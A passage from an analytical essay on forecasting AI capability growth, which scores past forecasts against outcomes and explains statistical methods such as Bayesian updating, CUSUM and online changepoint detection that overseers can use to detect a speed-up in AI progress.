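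| Most forecasters | Work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% | too slow | Todd |
| AI 2027 | Largest AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion | too slow | Todd |
| Most forecasters | Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 | too slow | Todd |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 | too slow | Todd |
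| Todd | FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 | too slow | Todd |
| Todd | LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 | too slow | Todd |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a maths problem like the Millennium Prize problems | about 2054 | September 2026 | too slow | Todd |

Nine of the twelve forecasts were too slow. If errors were independent and equally likely in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur 15% of the time. But the errors are not independent, since four of the forecasts concern revenue and two concern the same benchmark, so the count alone is weak evidence of a general lag.

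The timing of the scoring is a bigger problem. A forecast for December 2026 that is too low can fail in April, as soon as the real figure passes it, but one that is too high can't fail until the year is over. Five of the nine slow forecasts failed before their deadlines in this way. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may well prove too high, but it isn't in the table because it is still open. Among the seven forecasts whose deadlines have passed, four were too slow and three too fast.

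The early failures still matter because some were so large. The best FrontierMath score was almost three times Todd's forecast with more than three months to go, and Todd had been more bullish than most. But nobody can tell how one-sided the forecasts for 2026 were until the high ones come due too.

Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most and that AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

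AI 2027 also predicted faster progress than has occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in February 2026 that progress on its quantitative measures was at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, a change that the scenario places a year away takes about 18 months. Preliminary data to July raised the estimate to about 75%. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories had already given 75% in February, with a median of 84%, though Lifland and Kokotajlo consider this a worse indicator.

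One of their grades depends on whether an error in their own chart is corrected. The time horizon at 80% success grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from their original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the path they had published by mistake. Both scorings are self-assessments, but Lifland and Kokotajlo published a spreadsheet of every quantitative prediction, which makes it harder to leave out the ones that turned out badly.

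### Forecasts between two trends

Todd's explanation for the slow forecasts fits the account of careful learning. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last or progress would return to its old pace, and Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the two. Someone who reasonably thought the two trends equally likely would have forecast growth of 11.9 points a year on the ECI, halfway between 8.3 and 15.5. From March 2025 to the end of 2026, that forecast falls about 6.4 points behind the faster trend. At five points per doubling, it underestimates the time horizon by a factor of about 2.4.

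Cotra gave the faster trend less weight in January 2026. In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra wrote that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours to allow for a faster recent trend, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 was then 289 minutes. Starting from that estimate, the horizon would reach 20 hours by 31 December if it doubled every 196 days, and 110 hours if it doubled every 89 days, the rate in METR's re-estimate that month. Measured in doublings, Cotra's median is only about a tenth of the way from the slower trend to the faster one.

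Three weeks after the forecast, Anthropic released Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was already half of what Cotra expected for December. Cotra's revised guess of more than 100 hours is close to where the faster trend leads. By April a model may have passed 24 hours. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimates a horizon of around 40 hours for Mythos Preview, based on its score on Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR's longest task takes 30 hours, so its tests could not measure a horizon that long.

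Cotra had already raised the forecast above the long-run trend, and it was still too low. Errors like this would produce a positive b, but a single case can't establish one. The regression needs many people who each forecast the same quantity several times, and a known outcome to compare with their forecasts. Cotra's second guess has no outcome yet, and may never have one if METR can't build long enough tasks. Panels such as LEAP could supply the data by asking the same people the same questions every few months.

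### A forecast of a plateau

Some researchers warned of the opposite error. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February that METR's data fit a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They took the horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025 and fitted a sigmoid, or S-shaped, curve:

h = γ / (1 + exp(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

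Here h is the time horizon, d the release date and γ the ceiling, while δ₁ and δ₂ set the steepness and timing of the rise. The curve grows almost exponentially at first, is steepest at its midpoint and then levels off. The best fit put the midpoint at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper.

The second model multiplies two sigmoids, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning. When progress in one technology slows, the next can keep overall growth looking exponential until that one slows too. This model puts the midpoint of the reasoning sigmoid at 6 June 2026, and its forecasts stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026.

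Later models rule out the single curve. A sigmoid is at half its ceiling at its midpoint, so it can at most double from there. METR estimated 91 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 and 137 minutes for GPT-5 that August, so a midpoint between them implies a ceiling of roughly three to four and a half hours. Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025 and isn't among the 15 models, was slightly above that range at 4.8 hours. Even the bottom of the confidence interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, is above it. The ECI supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI gives 147.5 for OpenAI's o3-pro in June 2025 and 162.5 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a year later, a 15-point rise that corresponds to about three doublings of the horizon.

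The two-part model has been tested for less time, because its forecasts differ from the exponential's only from July 2026. Epoch AI's scores for that month include no new record, but two-month gaps between records are common. FrontierMath scores had reached 94% by September, and in November Kinniment and colleagues still described capabilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly. So far this evidence counts against a plateau, but it can't refute the model, because Ge and colleagues allow that a new breakthrough would restart growth.

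Their statistical case was also weaker than the fit suggests. The single sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But METR had fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons, while Ge and colleagues measured errors in the horizons themselves, so the longest horizons dominate the result. They also tested each curve on the data they had used to fit it. They acknowledge both problems and offer the plateau as a plausible alternative. The post *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* supports that more modest claim, because several curves fitted METR's results about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

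### The speed-up since late 2025

Progress seems to have sped up again in late 2025, at least at Anthropic. METR compared growth on Anthropic's version of the ECI since October 2025 with growth between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that growth became 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, so the interval understates the uncertainty.

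METR's figure falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

The public ECI also leaves it unclear whether progress has sped up. Epoch AI describes growth since September 2024 as a straight line. Yet the record score rose at 12.8 points a year from then to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, and at 18.2 points a year from there to Fable 5 in June 2026, or 1.4 times as fast. Moving the dividing point six weeks later, to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, cuts that ratio to 1.2. Mowshowitz notes that public models alone could support a one-off jump at Mythos Preview with no other change of pace. The case for a lasting speed-up depends on models that Anthropic has not released.

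Outsiders can't check the strongest evidence because Anthropic had it redacted. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

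METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and that other factors probably mattered in late 2025. METR's companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

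In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) found a sharper break in a narrower ability, planning AI experiments. In their benchmark, the model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a second model, the same in every run, writes the code. At least two human experts attempted each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt sets the baseline. A model's compute multiplier is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the computing time the model needed.

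Among leading models, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, and every 3.0 months after that (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). The multiplier for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3. TasteVal includes Opus 5.5, which dates from September 2026, so its results were published at least nine months after the doubling sped up.

The same runs show no clear break in the quality of the final result (p = 0.12 in the test for a break). Judged by the best score they could reach within the full budget, models improved steadily, with a doubling time of 14.6 months, even as they became much quicker at matching the expert. After December 2025, an overseer would have had to revise estimates of the speed of AI research but could have kept using the old trend to forecast final scores.

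TasteVal's tasks are unusually tidy, with fast and reliable scoring. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule on four tasks, the multipliers of an older and a newer model both fell by roughly half. Messier conditions therefore seem to lower the multiplier, but these results don't suggest that they change its growth rate.

### Slow learning and other causes of error

In spring 2026 Todd considered whether Mythos Preview marked the start of an acceleration, and thought a fluke or an unusually large increase in training compute was a more likely explanation than faster research. Todd also named signs to watch over the next three months. One was whether the next major releases would score above trend on the ECI, and GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5 scored close to Epoch AI's straight line. Another was better estimates of how much AI helps researchers, and unlike the ECI scores, those later suggested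 an acceleration.

Anthropic's researchers had estimated that that help raised their output to about four times its normal level. Todd, like Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, thought a figure of 1.6 was more realistic, which would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's central estimate is much higher.

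Cotra estimated how much help researchers would need to double the pace of progress. Progress comes from computing power as well as better algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, researchers need the square of that speed-up, or about 4 to 9 times their normal output. Cotra settles on about 10 because the easiest discoveries come first. Anthropic's staff now report about 12. If METR is right about both the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it, the estimate of 1.6 was probably too low in the spring, or the true figure rose very quickly afterwards.

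The doubters had some evidence. METR had found that AI tools made experienced developers about 20% slower in early 2025, and Todd cites METR's finding that software engineers greatly overestimate their own gains. But in February, METR (2026) reported that more developers were refusing to take part in the follow-up study because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made the measured speed-up too low. If the people who refuse are those who gain most, the bias grows as the tools improve. The estimates of someone who trusted such a study would fall further behind the real speed-up, even if they updated correctly on every result.

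Other measurement errors matter less for lag. ErnestScribbler found that METR's time horizons would be 28% to 47% higher if the analysis accounted for human experts' failed attempts. This correction raises the horizons of old and new models alike, so it hardly affects the doubling time.

In December 2024 the median AI researcher expected AI to need about 29 years to solve an unsolved maths problem like the Millennium Prize problems. AI did it in 21 months. Slow learning about the trend can't explain this error, because even if the researchers had missed the 2024 acceleration, progress at 1.85 times the expected pace would still have taken about 16 years. They must have misjudged how far existing abilities were from the goal. Todd, who gave the event a 7% chance by the end of 2027, had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights.

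Todd also admits misjudging benchmark scores. When a model improves steadily, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, but Todd had treated it as equal to a rise from 10% to 12%. This mistake makes forecasts rise too slowly for any benchmark with low scores, whether or not a break has occurred. By the end of 2025, Todd had corrected it and had stopped forecasting halfway between the two trends, and reports more accurate forecasts since.

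Mowshowitz argues that anyone who made a major revision after METR's report must have been mistaken before it. One large revision doesn't show that, since careful forecasters also get surprised. His argument is stronger against people who had already underestimated the 2024 acceleration and then gave little weight to the chance of another, as Todd concedes he did. But expecting further acceleration also led to errors. Lifland and Kokotajlo built it into AI 2027, and most of their quantitative predictions for 2025 were too fast.

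## Judging whether a break has happened

How long a careful evaluator takes to accept that a break has happened depends heavily on how likely they thought one was beforehand. Suppose an evaluator checks the highest ECI score to date once a quarter and knows that it grows at either the old pace of 8 points a year or the new pace of 15.5. These rates are close to Epoch AI's estimates for the years before and after April 2024. The expected gain is 2 points a quarter at the old pace and 3.875 at the new one. Actual gains vary independently each quarter around these averages, with an assumed standard deviation of 1.5 points.

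The sums are easiest in log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, because evidence then adds up instead of multiplying. A quarterly gain of x points adds

log likelihood ratio = (3.875 − 2)/1.5² × (x − 2.94) = 0.83 × (x − 2.94)

where 2.94 is the midpoint between the two expected gains. A gain above the midpoint counts in favour of a break, and a gain below it counts against. After a break the average gain is 0.94 points above the midpoint, so each quarter adds about 0.78 to the log odds.

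Being 95% sure that a break has happened means odds of 19 to 1, or log odds of 2.94. An evaluator who starts at 1% has log odds of −4.60 and needs evidence that raises them by 7.54, which takes about ten quarters. One who starts at 20% needs a rise of 4.33, which takes about five and a half.

| Prior probability of a break | Quarters to reach 50% | Quarters to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9 | 9.7 |
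| 5% | 3.8 | 7.5 |
| 10% | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| 20% | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| 50% | 0 | 3.8 |

These figures assume average luck. About one time in six, an evaluator who started at 1% would still give the break less than a one-in-three chance after ten quarters. (The 95% is only for illustration, since the probability at which to act depends on the costs of acting and of waiting.)

The example is pessimistic in treating a lucky gain as permanent. If the luck lies in the test, the next score returns to the trend, whereas after a break the scores move further from the old trend every quarter. With an error of 1.5 points in each score, the evidence for a break then adds up to 0.8 on average after one quarter, 3.9 after two and 10.9 after three. Evaluators who initially put the probability of a break at 1% and at 20% would both pass 95% in the third quarter.

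The ECI looks more like this second case. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, record scores since September 2024 scatter around the trend by about 1.2 points, and a score above the line doesn't help predict whether the next one will be above it. But the faster calculation also assumes that the evaluator knows the old trend line exactly. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives a 90% interval of 6 to 11 points a year for the old pace, so the line could be off by about two points within nine months. The real delay is probably somewhere between the two calculations, and the prior matters most when each result adds little evidence.

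### Choosing a prior

An evaluator can start with a prior based on how often breaks have happened. Epoch AI's data for the four years to December 2025 contain one apparent break in 16 quarters, or about 6% a quarter. At that rate, the chance of at least one break in the past year is 23%. A prior of 20% is therefore reasonable for an evaluator who asks once a year, whereas a prior of 1% would imply one break a century.

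One event is compatible with a rate of anywhere from about 0.3% to 30% a quarter, and the evidence that this break happened is only moderate. But even the low end implies slightly more than 1% a year, so an evaluator who starts at 1% needs some reason to think breaks are rarer than the record suggests.

Evaluators should also adjust the prior in response to news other than the scores. When OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, evaluators had a specific reason to expect a change in the process before there were enough scores to show one. The same applies when a developer announces a new training method or a much larger class of model. Evaluators should make this adjustment before seeing the new scores, because raising the prior in response to high scores would count the same evidence twice.

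### A limit on false alarms

A higher prior makes the evaluator quicker to accept a break, whether real or false. With a prior of 20%, the evaluator becomes 95% confident of a break once the likelihood ratio reaches 76, but with a prior of 1%, the ratio has to reach 1,881. There is a simple limit on how often chance alone would produce ratios this high, whatever the distribution of the data.

Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and multiplies it each quarter by that quarter's likelihood ratio. Let f₀(x) be the probability of a gain of x in the old regime and f₁(x) its probability in the new one. If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is

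sum over all x of f₀(x) × f₁(x)/f₀(x) = sum over all x of f₁(x) = 1

so the bet is fair. A gambler can't turn a fair bet into a profitable one by choosing when to stop. (The mathematical form of this is Doob's optional stopping theorem, which Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, list among the main tools of the field.) A gambler who plans to stop on reaching $K therefore still has $1 on average at most. If the chance of getting there is p, the average is at least p × K, so

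p × K ≤ 1, or p ≤ 1/K

If no break has happened, the evaluator who starts at 20% has at most a 1 in 76 chance (1.3%) of ever wrongly concluding from the likelihood ratio that one has. For the evaluator who starts at 1%, the limit is 0.05%. The added risk from the higher prior is small here compared with the four quarters it saves.

The limit holds however often the evaluator checks, which is not true of ordinary significance tests. If an evaluator runs ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%, and testing again after every new model has a similar effect. For example, Vera-Valdés (2026), in *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, ran a test at the end of every month from 1990 to 2025 to find when the speed-up in global warming first became detectable. In three of the five temperature datasets, the speed-up was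 detected six to seven and a half years earlier without a correction for the 432 tests than with one. In the other two, it was detected only without the correction.

The limit depends on describing the old regime correctly. If the old pace was 11 points a year, the top of Epoch AI's interval, and the evaluator assumes 8, the bet is no longer fair. The gambler's money then grows by an average of 87% a quarter even without a break. The limit on the chance of a false alarm rises from 1.3% to 42% for the evaluator who starts at 20%, and from 0.05% to 22% for the one who starts at 1%. The evaluator also has to fix the two hypotheses and the starting date in advance, because searching the data for the most suspicious starting point creates many chances for a false alarm.

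### Watching for a break at an unknown date

In practice nobody knows when to start counting. If the evaluator starts too early, quiet quarters from the old regime build up evidence against a break, and a later break has to overcome all of it. The cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for industrial inspection, avoids this by never letting the total fall below zero:

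W = the larger of 0 and (previous W + log likelihood ratio)

The evaluator starts W at zero and adds the log likelihood ratio of each new result, resetting W to zero whenever it would turn negative. When W reaches a chosen threshold b, the evaluator raises an alarm and can use the time of the last reset to estimate when the break occurred.

The table shows the rule applied to nine quarters of invented data, with the same two growth rates as before and a break after the fourth quarter. The last two columns give the probability that a break has happened, calculated with a Bayesian method.

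| Quarter | Gain | Log likelihood ratio | W | Probability if breaks come every 4 years | Probability if breaks come every 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | −0.36 | 0 | 4% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1.0 | −1.61 | 0 | 2% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 3.2 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 10% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 2.1 | −0.70 | 0 | 9% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 4.6 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 40% | 2% |
| 6 | 2.7 | −0.20 | 1.19 | 39% | 2% |
| 7 | 5.0 | 1.72 | 2.91 | 81% | 12% |
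| 8 | 3.1 | 0.14 | 3.04 | 84% | 13% |
| 9 | 4.1 | 0.97 | 4.01 | 94% | 29% |

With a threshold of 3, the alarm comes in quarter 8, a year after the break. A lower threshold raises the alarm earlier but also causes more false alarms. In an example from Xie and colleagues, the average of a noisy series rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 observations, too little to see on a chart. A threshold of 2 detects the change 60 observations later, while a threshold of 1 produces a false alarm at observation 112.

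CUSUM keeps restarting, so it will eventually raise a false alarm. The useful measure is the average wait until it does, and the gambling argument gives a minimum for it. Suppose a new gambler arrives every quarter with $1 and bets the same way as the others. The bets are fair, so after n quarters the gamblers together have $n on average. W is the logarithm of the richest gambler's money, so when W reaches the threshold b, the group has at least e^b dollars. The average wait for a false alarm is therefore at least e^b quarters. For a threshold of 3, this is 20 quarters, or five years.

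After a real break, W rises by about 0.78 a quarter, so a threshold of b gives a delay of roughly b/0.78 quarters, or just under four quarters when b is 3. Doubling the guaranteed time between false alarms adds 0.69 to the threshold and about 0.9 quarters to the delay. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that no other method can have a much shorter worst-case average delay when false alarms have to be very rare, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work.

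Many people use a cruder rule and check only whether each new result is surprising by itself, which statisticians call a Shewhart chart. Suppose the evaluator raises an alarm only if a single quarter's gain is at least three standard deviations above the old average, or 6.5 points. False alarms then occur about once in 740 quarters, but after a break the chance of an alarm is only 4% a quarter, so the average wait is 25 quarters. CUSUM with the same false alarm rate takes about eight and a half quarters, because several moderately high scores together can be strong evidence even if none is surprising by itself.

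One weakness of CUSUM is that the evaluator has to specify the new pace in advance. If growth rises from 8 points a year to 11.5 and the rule is set for 15.5, the average gain of 2.875 points is still just below the midpoint. W then tends to fall back to zero, and the evaluator may miss a 44% increase in pace for years. *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM statistics* (2021) warns that a poor choice can greatly weaken the test. It describes Lorden's remedy of looking for all changes above a minimum size, and develops a faster method that needs no minimum.

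### Probabilities instead of alarms

Overseers often need the probability that a break has happened more than they need an alarm. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) describes a method that updates this probability after every observation. It assigns a probability to every possible run length, which is the time since the last break. If the last break could have come one, two or ten quarters ago, the evaluator has a separate forecast for each case, based only on the data since that break.

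When a new result arrives, the evaluator

1. works out how probable the result was under each run length's forecast, and multiplies the probability of that run length by this figure;
2. splits each product in two, moving a share H to a run length of zero (a break has just happened) and letting the rest continue with a run length one quarter longer;
3. rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1;
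4. updates the forecast for each run length with the new result, and averages the forecasts, weighted by probability, to predict the next one.

The share H is the hazard rate, the prior probability of a break in any period. If breaks come once every four years on average, H is 1/16 per quarter. A larger H makes the method more sensitive, as *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022) notes.

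The last two columns of the table use a simplified version with two known growth rates and at most one break. Before each quarter, the evaluator raises the probability p that a break has happened to p + (1 − p)H, then applies Bayes' rule. Although the evaluators in the two columns see the same scores and reason equally well, by quarter 9, five quarters after the break, one is 94% sure it has happened and the other thinks it unlikely.

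The full method estimates the new pace from the data since each possible break, so the evaluator doesn't need to know it beforehand. Having to estimate the pace makes the method slower than the simplified version, just as having to learn the new growth rate slowed Lewis's traders. Its forecasts also become less certain straight after a break, when few results belong to the new run. Adams and MacKay saw this in measurements from drilling a well, where the readings shift abruptly from one layer of rock to the next. This is useful to an overseer because a forecast that has just lost most of its relevant data should have a wide range.

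Adams and MacKay assume that results within a run vary around a constant average. ECI scores keep rising, so an evaluator who fed them directly into the method would keep finding breaks. The quarterly gains fit the assumption better.

### What an alarm is worth

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tests a detection rule of this general kind on simulated data. The researchers simulated AI models whose capabilities grew steadily until a chosen date and faster afterwards, and gave each model scores on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. They then estimated capabilities from the scores alone and fitted two connected straight lines to the leading models. They counted an acceleration as detected if the second line was steeper than the first by more than a set factor.

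When all models accelerated and the noise was moderate, this rule detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Noise affected detection time the most, and an eightfold increase in noise made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when every model sped up than when only a quarter of them did. Surprisingly, an eightfold increase in pace took about as long to detect as a doubling.

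Two to three months is far quicker than the ten quarters in the first example. The simulations had more data, with 60 models a year in one set-up compared with about 37 in Epoch AI's analysis of the 2024 break, but the rule also required much less evidence. When there was no acceleration, it gave a false alarm in 38% of simulations on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record.

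Suppose an evaluator gives a break a 20% chance and the rule detects 90% of real breaks, an assumed figure. After an alarm, the probability of a break is

(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.38) = 0.18/0.484 = 37%

The probability of a break would be 62% with the lowest false-alarm rate, 14%, and 29% with the highest, 54%. The evaluator would need about five alarms in a row, each from independent data, to get from 20% to 95%.

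The absence of an alarm is more informative. It lowers the probability of a break from 20% to about 4%, because the rule would rarely miss a real one. An overseer could therefore use such a rule as a quick first check and do the more laborious work of running new tests only when it goes off. The researchers recommend a similar use, alongside other evidence, but they call their method "*ad hoc*" and suggest that established techniques from sequential testing might do better.

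On the real data, the rule placed a break in April 2024. Growth rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year on the paper's scale, a ratio of 1.95. The researchers had set the threshold at 2, so the largest speed-up in the record narrowly failed to count as an acceleration. Including the sparser data from before 2023 lowers the ratio to about 1.7. A cut-off like this discards information, because a ratio of 1.95 is almost as strong evidence as one of 2.05. An evaluator who converted the growth ratio into a likelihood ratio would have updated by nearly the same amount in both cases.

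### Breaks and smooth curves

All these methods compare steady growth with a sudden change, so they can report a break, and even a date for it, when growth has only been speeding up gradually.

An upward-curving parabola, for example, has no break, but a single straight line fits it badly, running too low at both ends and too high in the middle. If we split the data at the midpoint and fit a separate line to each half, the parabola strays only a quarter as far from the lines, because each covers half the distance. The squared errors fall to a sixteenth, so adding a "break" removes 94% of the misfit.

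Vera-Valdés proved a general version in 2026. For any trend that bends upward as a power of time, or even more gently, as time multiplied by its logarithm, the improvement from fitting two lines instead of one does not shrink to zero as the record grows. With enough data, the standard test for a break is therefore practically certain to find one. Such a finding shows that the rate of growth has changed, but not that it changed suddenly, and the estimated date may not correspond to any event. The proof concerns what happens as data accumulate, so it doesn't establish how often the test would go wrong on records as short as those in AI. Epoch AI's trend since September 2024, for example, rests on 13 scores.

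A better approach is to test curves and breaks against each other, as Epoch AI did in April 2026. Its eight candidates were a single straight line, a line with at most one bend, four curves that steepen gradually, a hyperbola (which rises to infinity at a finite date), and a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Epoch AI fitted each candidate to the early part of the data, measured how well it predicted the next six months, added one more observation, and repeated. This is a fairer test than comparing how well each curve fits the data used to fit it, because a flexible curve can follow past noise closely and still predict badly.

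Across the three measures that showed acceleration, the pair of lines predicted best, with the line for reasoning models about two to three times as steep as the other. But on each measure separately, several of the upward-bending curves also predicted well, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. To test the ranking, it repeated the comparison with single observations or short stretches of data left out, and kept any curve that predicted better than the top-ranked one in at least 5% of these trials.

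The success of the pair of lines is also weaker evidence for a sudden break than it seems. Epoch AI sorted the models by type as well as by date, and for several months developers were releasing both types. The pair of lines therefore uses information about the probable cause that a curve based only on dates lacks. Epoch AI adds that the label "reasoning" covers several changes made within a few months of each other, including more reinforcement learning (training by reward) and more computing power used for each answer. If the industry adopted these changes gradually, the result would be something between a break and a curve.

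The newest data matter most to an overseer but are the hardest to classify. Break tests usually don't look for breaks near the ends of the record, where one of the two lines would have too few points to determine its slope. Epoch AI skipped the first and last tenth of the dates when it dated the 2024 break. Without this precaution, the estimated slope can depend heavily on where the break is placed. According to an Anthropic statement quoted in the discussion of *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the old trend on the company's index, and Anthropic's estimate of the new slope more than doubled when the company placed the break one model later.

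### When the difference matters

Many decisions don't depend on whether growth jumped or curved. An overseer who wants to know if a current model can help build a weapon has to test that model, whatever the shape of the trend. The shape also has little effect on short forecasts. A smooth curve with the same average growth before and after April 2024 as Epoch AI's two lines would have a growth rate that rises by about 3.5 points a year each year, reaching about 18.5 points a year by December 2025. With a break, the rate would stay at 15.5. From 11 December 2025 to 9 June 2026, the curve implies a gain of about 9.5 points and the straight line 7.6. The record in Epoch AI's later data rose by 7.4, which favours the line, but only by about two to one, given how much individual scores scatter.

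The forecasts differ more over longer periods. For the two years from December 2025, the straight line implies a gain of 31 points and the curve implies 44. That 13-point difference corresponds to more than two doublings of METR's time horizon. Vera-Valdés found the same pattern in the temperature data, where curves that agree closely up to 2025 diverge by 2050. An overseer deciding how much testing capacity to build, or how soon to review a rule, therefore needs to know whether the straight line or the curve is right, or to plan for both.

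The same difference affects test schedules. If evaluators want to run a full set of tests every time capabilities rise by 4 points, they would need to test about every three months after a break. Under the smooth curve, the interval shrinks from 2.6 months at the end of 2025 to 1.9 months two years later, so a schedule corrected only once would soon be out of date.

The distinction between a single break and a smooth curve matters most directly for rules that refer to a change of pace. After a single break, growth is 1.85 times its old rate, whichever earlier years the overseer compares it with. On a smooth curve, the ratio depends on the baseline. The pace in December 2025 is 1.5 times that of April 2024 and 4.4 times that of December 2021, so a company could be well below a threshold of doubled progress or far above it.

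## Deciding how much old evidence to keep

An evaluator who thinks a break has probably happened still has to produce an estimate, usually with only a few results from the new regime. Using only those results makes the estimate noisy. Adding older results reduces the noise but biases the estimate towards the old regime, which may be over.

Economists study this choice with models of adaptive learning, in which people re-estimate a forecasting rule whenever a new observation arrives. Evans and Honkapohja, in the dictionary entry *Learning in Macroeconomics*, compare such people to econometricians, who also have to work out from past data how the economy behaves. For a quantity that varies around a fixed average, the simplest rule is

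new estimate = old estimate + gain × (latest result − old estimate)

The part in brackets is the forecast error. Suppose the evaluator estimates the pace of progress at 2 ECI points a quarter, and the record then rises by 4 points. With a gain of 0.1 the new estimate is 2.2, and with a gain of 0.3 it is 2.6.

### Equal weights and fading weights

If the gain for result number t is 1/t, the estimate is the average of all results so far. The gain shrinks as results accumulate, falling to 4% by the 25th. While the regime lasts, old results are as informative as new ones, so averaging makes good use of the data.

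With a constant gain g, the latest result has a weight of g, the one before it g(1 − g), the one before that g(1 − g)², and so on. When g is 0.1, these weights are 10%, 9% and 8.1%, and a result from 24 tests earlier has a weight of 0.8%. Evans and Honkapohja describe concern about structural change as the natural reason to give older data less weight in this way.

Suppose the true average changes once, after 24 results. Ignoring noise, if an evaluator weights all results equally, their estimate will have moved n/(24 + n) of the way from the old average to the new one after n more results. With a constant gain g, it will have moved 1 − (1 − g)ⁿ of the way.

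| New results | Gap closed, equal weights | Gap closed, gain 0.1 | Gap closed, gain 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 10% | 30% |
| 2 | 8% | 19% | 51% |
| 4 | 14% | 34% | 76% |
| 7 | 23% | 52% | 92% |
| 12 | 33% | 72% | 99% |
| 24 | 50% | 92% | over 99.9% |

With equal weighting, it takes 24 new results, or six years of quarterly tests, to close half the gap. It takes about seven results with a gain of 0.1 and about two with a gain of 0.3. Closing 90% of the gap takes 216 results with equal weighting, 22 with a gain of 0.1, and seven with a gain of 0.3.

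The price of a constant gain is noise that never goes away. After each update, the estimate is made up of 1 − g parts old estimate and g parts new result. If V is the long-run variance of the estimate and σ² the variance of a single result, then

V = (1 − g)²V + g²σ², which gives V = σ² × g/(2 − g)

With a gain of 0.1, V is 5.3% of σ², so the estimate is as noisy as an average of 19 results, however many the evaluator has collected. With a gain of 0.3, V is 17.6% of σ², and the estimate is as noisy as an average of fewer than six. If the quarterly rise in the ECI record has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as in the earlier example, the estimated annual pace has a standard deviation of 1.4 points with the lower gain and 2.5 with the higher. An evaluator using the higher gain would often report that progress had sped up or slowed down by two or three points a year when the true pace hadn't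 changed.

A forecast updated with a constant gain also never catches up with smooth acceleration. If the true pace rises by s every quarter and the gain is g, the estimate rises as fast as the true pace only when g × error equals s, so the forecast stays s/g too low. On the smooth curve from the previous section, the annual pace rises by about 0.9 points each quarter. A gain of 0.1 would leave the forecast permanently almost 9 points a year too low, and a gain of 0.3 about 3 points. The evaluator can remove this lag by also estimating how fast the pace is changing, but must then learn one more quantity from the same few results.

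### Raising the gain after a surprise

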